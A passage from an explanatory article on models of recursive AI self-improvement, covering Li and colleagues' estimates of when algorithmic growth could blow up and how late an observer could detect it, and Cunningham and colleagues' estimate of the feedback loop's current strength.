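| 1.9 | 7 months |

To account for uncertainty about the ratio, Li and colleagues chose a log-normal distribution that matches the 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094. Under this distribution, growth has a 74.3% chance of blowing up. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite because ratios barely above 1 lead to extremely long waits. Overall, the chance of a blow-up within five years of full automation is about 63%. Li and colleagues call their numbers illustrations, not forecasts, and don't vouch for the interval or the distribution.

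In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and each one shortens the average wait for the next. This randomness doesn't affect whether growth blows up, but it adds to the uncertainty about when, especially if progress comes in a few large steps. This table again uses GovAI's central estimates.

| Effect of each improvement on efficiency | Average time to blow-up | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
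| 1% better | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months |
| 10% better | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months |
| Twice as good | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months |

In this model, the uncertainty shrinks in days as the event approaches, but not relative to the time left. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the average time left is always 4.2 times the expected wait for the next improvement, and the 90% range runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait. The range is therefore about 5 to 17 years when the average is ten years, and about 5 to 17 days when it is ten days. More observations can improve the estimate of the returns ratio, but they can't reduce this randomness.

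A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the blow-up would have to start while the expected wait for the next doubling was still at least 5.6 months. In GovAI's calculation, the wait is only 4.5 months at the outset, so starting then would already be too late for a 95% chance.

### How late the warning could come

Governments might hope to recognize the acceleration early even if they can't predict when it will end. Li and colleagues tested whether this is possible under conditions that strongly favour the observer. The observer sees every improvement, knows the original pace, and knows exactly how much faster improvements would come if growth were accelerating. The observer only has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

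When each improvement speeds things up only slightly, the number of improvements the observer needs to see is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3).

For a 5% error rate, z is 1.645, which makes the first part 3.19. The symbol ℓ stands for the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement. For improvements that double efficiency, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 2 = 0.27, so the second part is 2.39. Their product is 7.6, which rounds up to 8. Doublings are rather large for this approximation, and the exact calculation gives 9.

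Each improvement reduces the expected time left to 76.3% of what it was. After nine improvements, 0.763^9 = 8.8% of the original expected time remains. On average, the ninth improvement comes after 17.3 months (which matches the median wait above only by coincidence), and the blow-up is then 1.7 months away. By then AI is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs to see 130 of them, but these arrive within about 6.6 months, when 60% of the expected time is still left. Many small steps give a much earlier warning than a few big ones because their random delays average out.

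A real observer would also have to estimate the original pace from the same data. Li and colleagues suggest, without a proof, that this would take about 1.6 times as many improvements. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer would need roughly 14 of them, and about 2% of the expected time would then be left. But the observer could also use evidence other than arrival times, such as the share of research that AI does, and might detect the loop before progress visibly speeds up.

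### Signs that the loop is running

AI companies already publish such figures. Besides its 26% figure for research and development done with little supervision, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday.

These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster it makes them. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI does 80% of the coding instantly. That leaves 68% of the work, so the project finishes only about 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that its computing power was growing at the same time, and that people still had to steer the work.

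Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop's strength. They multiply the returns ratio by two other numbers, the effect of AI capability on research effort and the effect of software efficiency on capability. If the product is above 1, acceleration sustains itself without more chips or people. This would require each extra point of capability on Epoch's index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents, about 60% of the required effect.

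That estimate is based on how much AI has reportedly sped up engineers, so it is too high if faster engineering doesn't speed up research by as much. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. At a strength of 0.6, each gain in efficiency leads to another 0.6 times as large, and so on, for a total of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ..., or 2.5 times the original gain. If the strength stays constant and companies keep adding chips and staff as before, the pace of progress in algorithms eventually rises to 2.5 times what it would be without the loop and stays there. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace is therefore consistent with a loop that is still too weak to sustain its own acceleration.

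A strength above 1 also might not last, because AI may be much better at improving some parts of its own development than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The same work would still need 50.5% of the original computing power, so development overall would be less than twice as efficient, and further gains in the same process would add almost nothing. Progress would speed up sharply and then slow again unless AI began to improve the other process too.

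The gains might also be confined to tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as optimizing code. Efficiency could then accelerate more than the abilities that matter to the wider economy, and a correct date for the acceleration in efficiency wouldn't be a date for transformative AI.

Better estimates depend mostly on data that AI companies hold. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The first two would let outsiders calculate the returns ratio much more accurately, and the third would help show how much of the research AI is doing.
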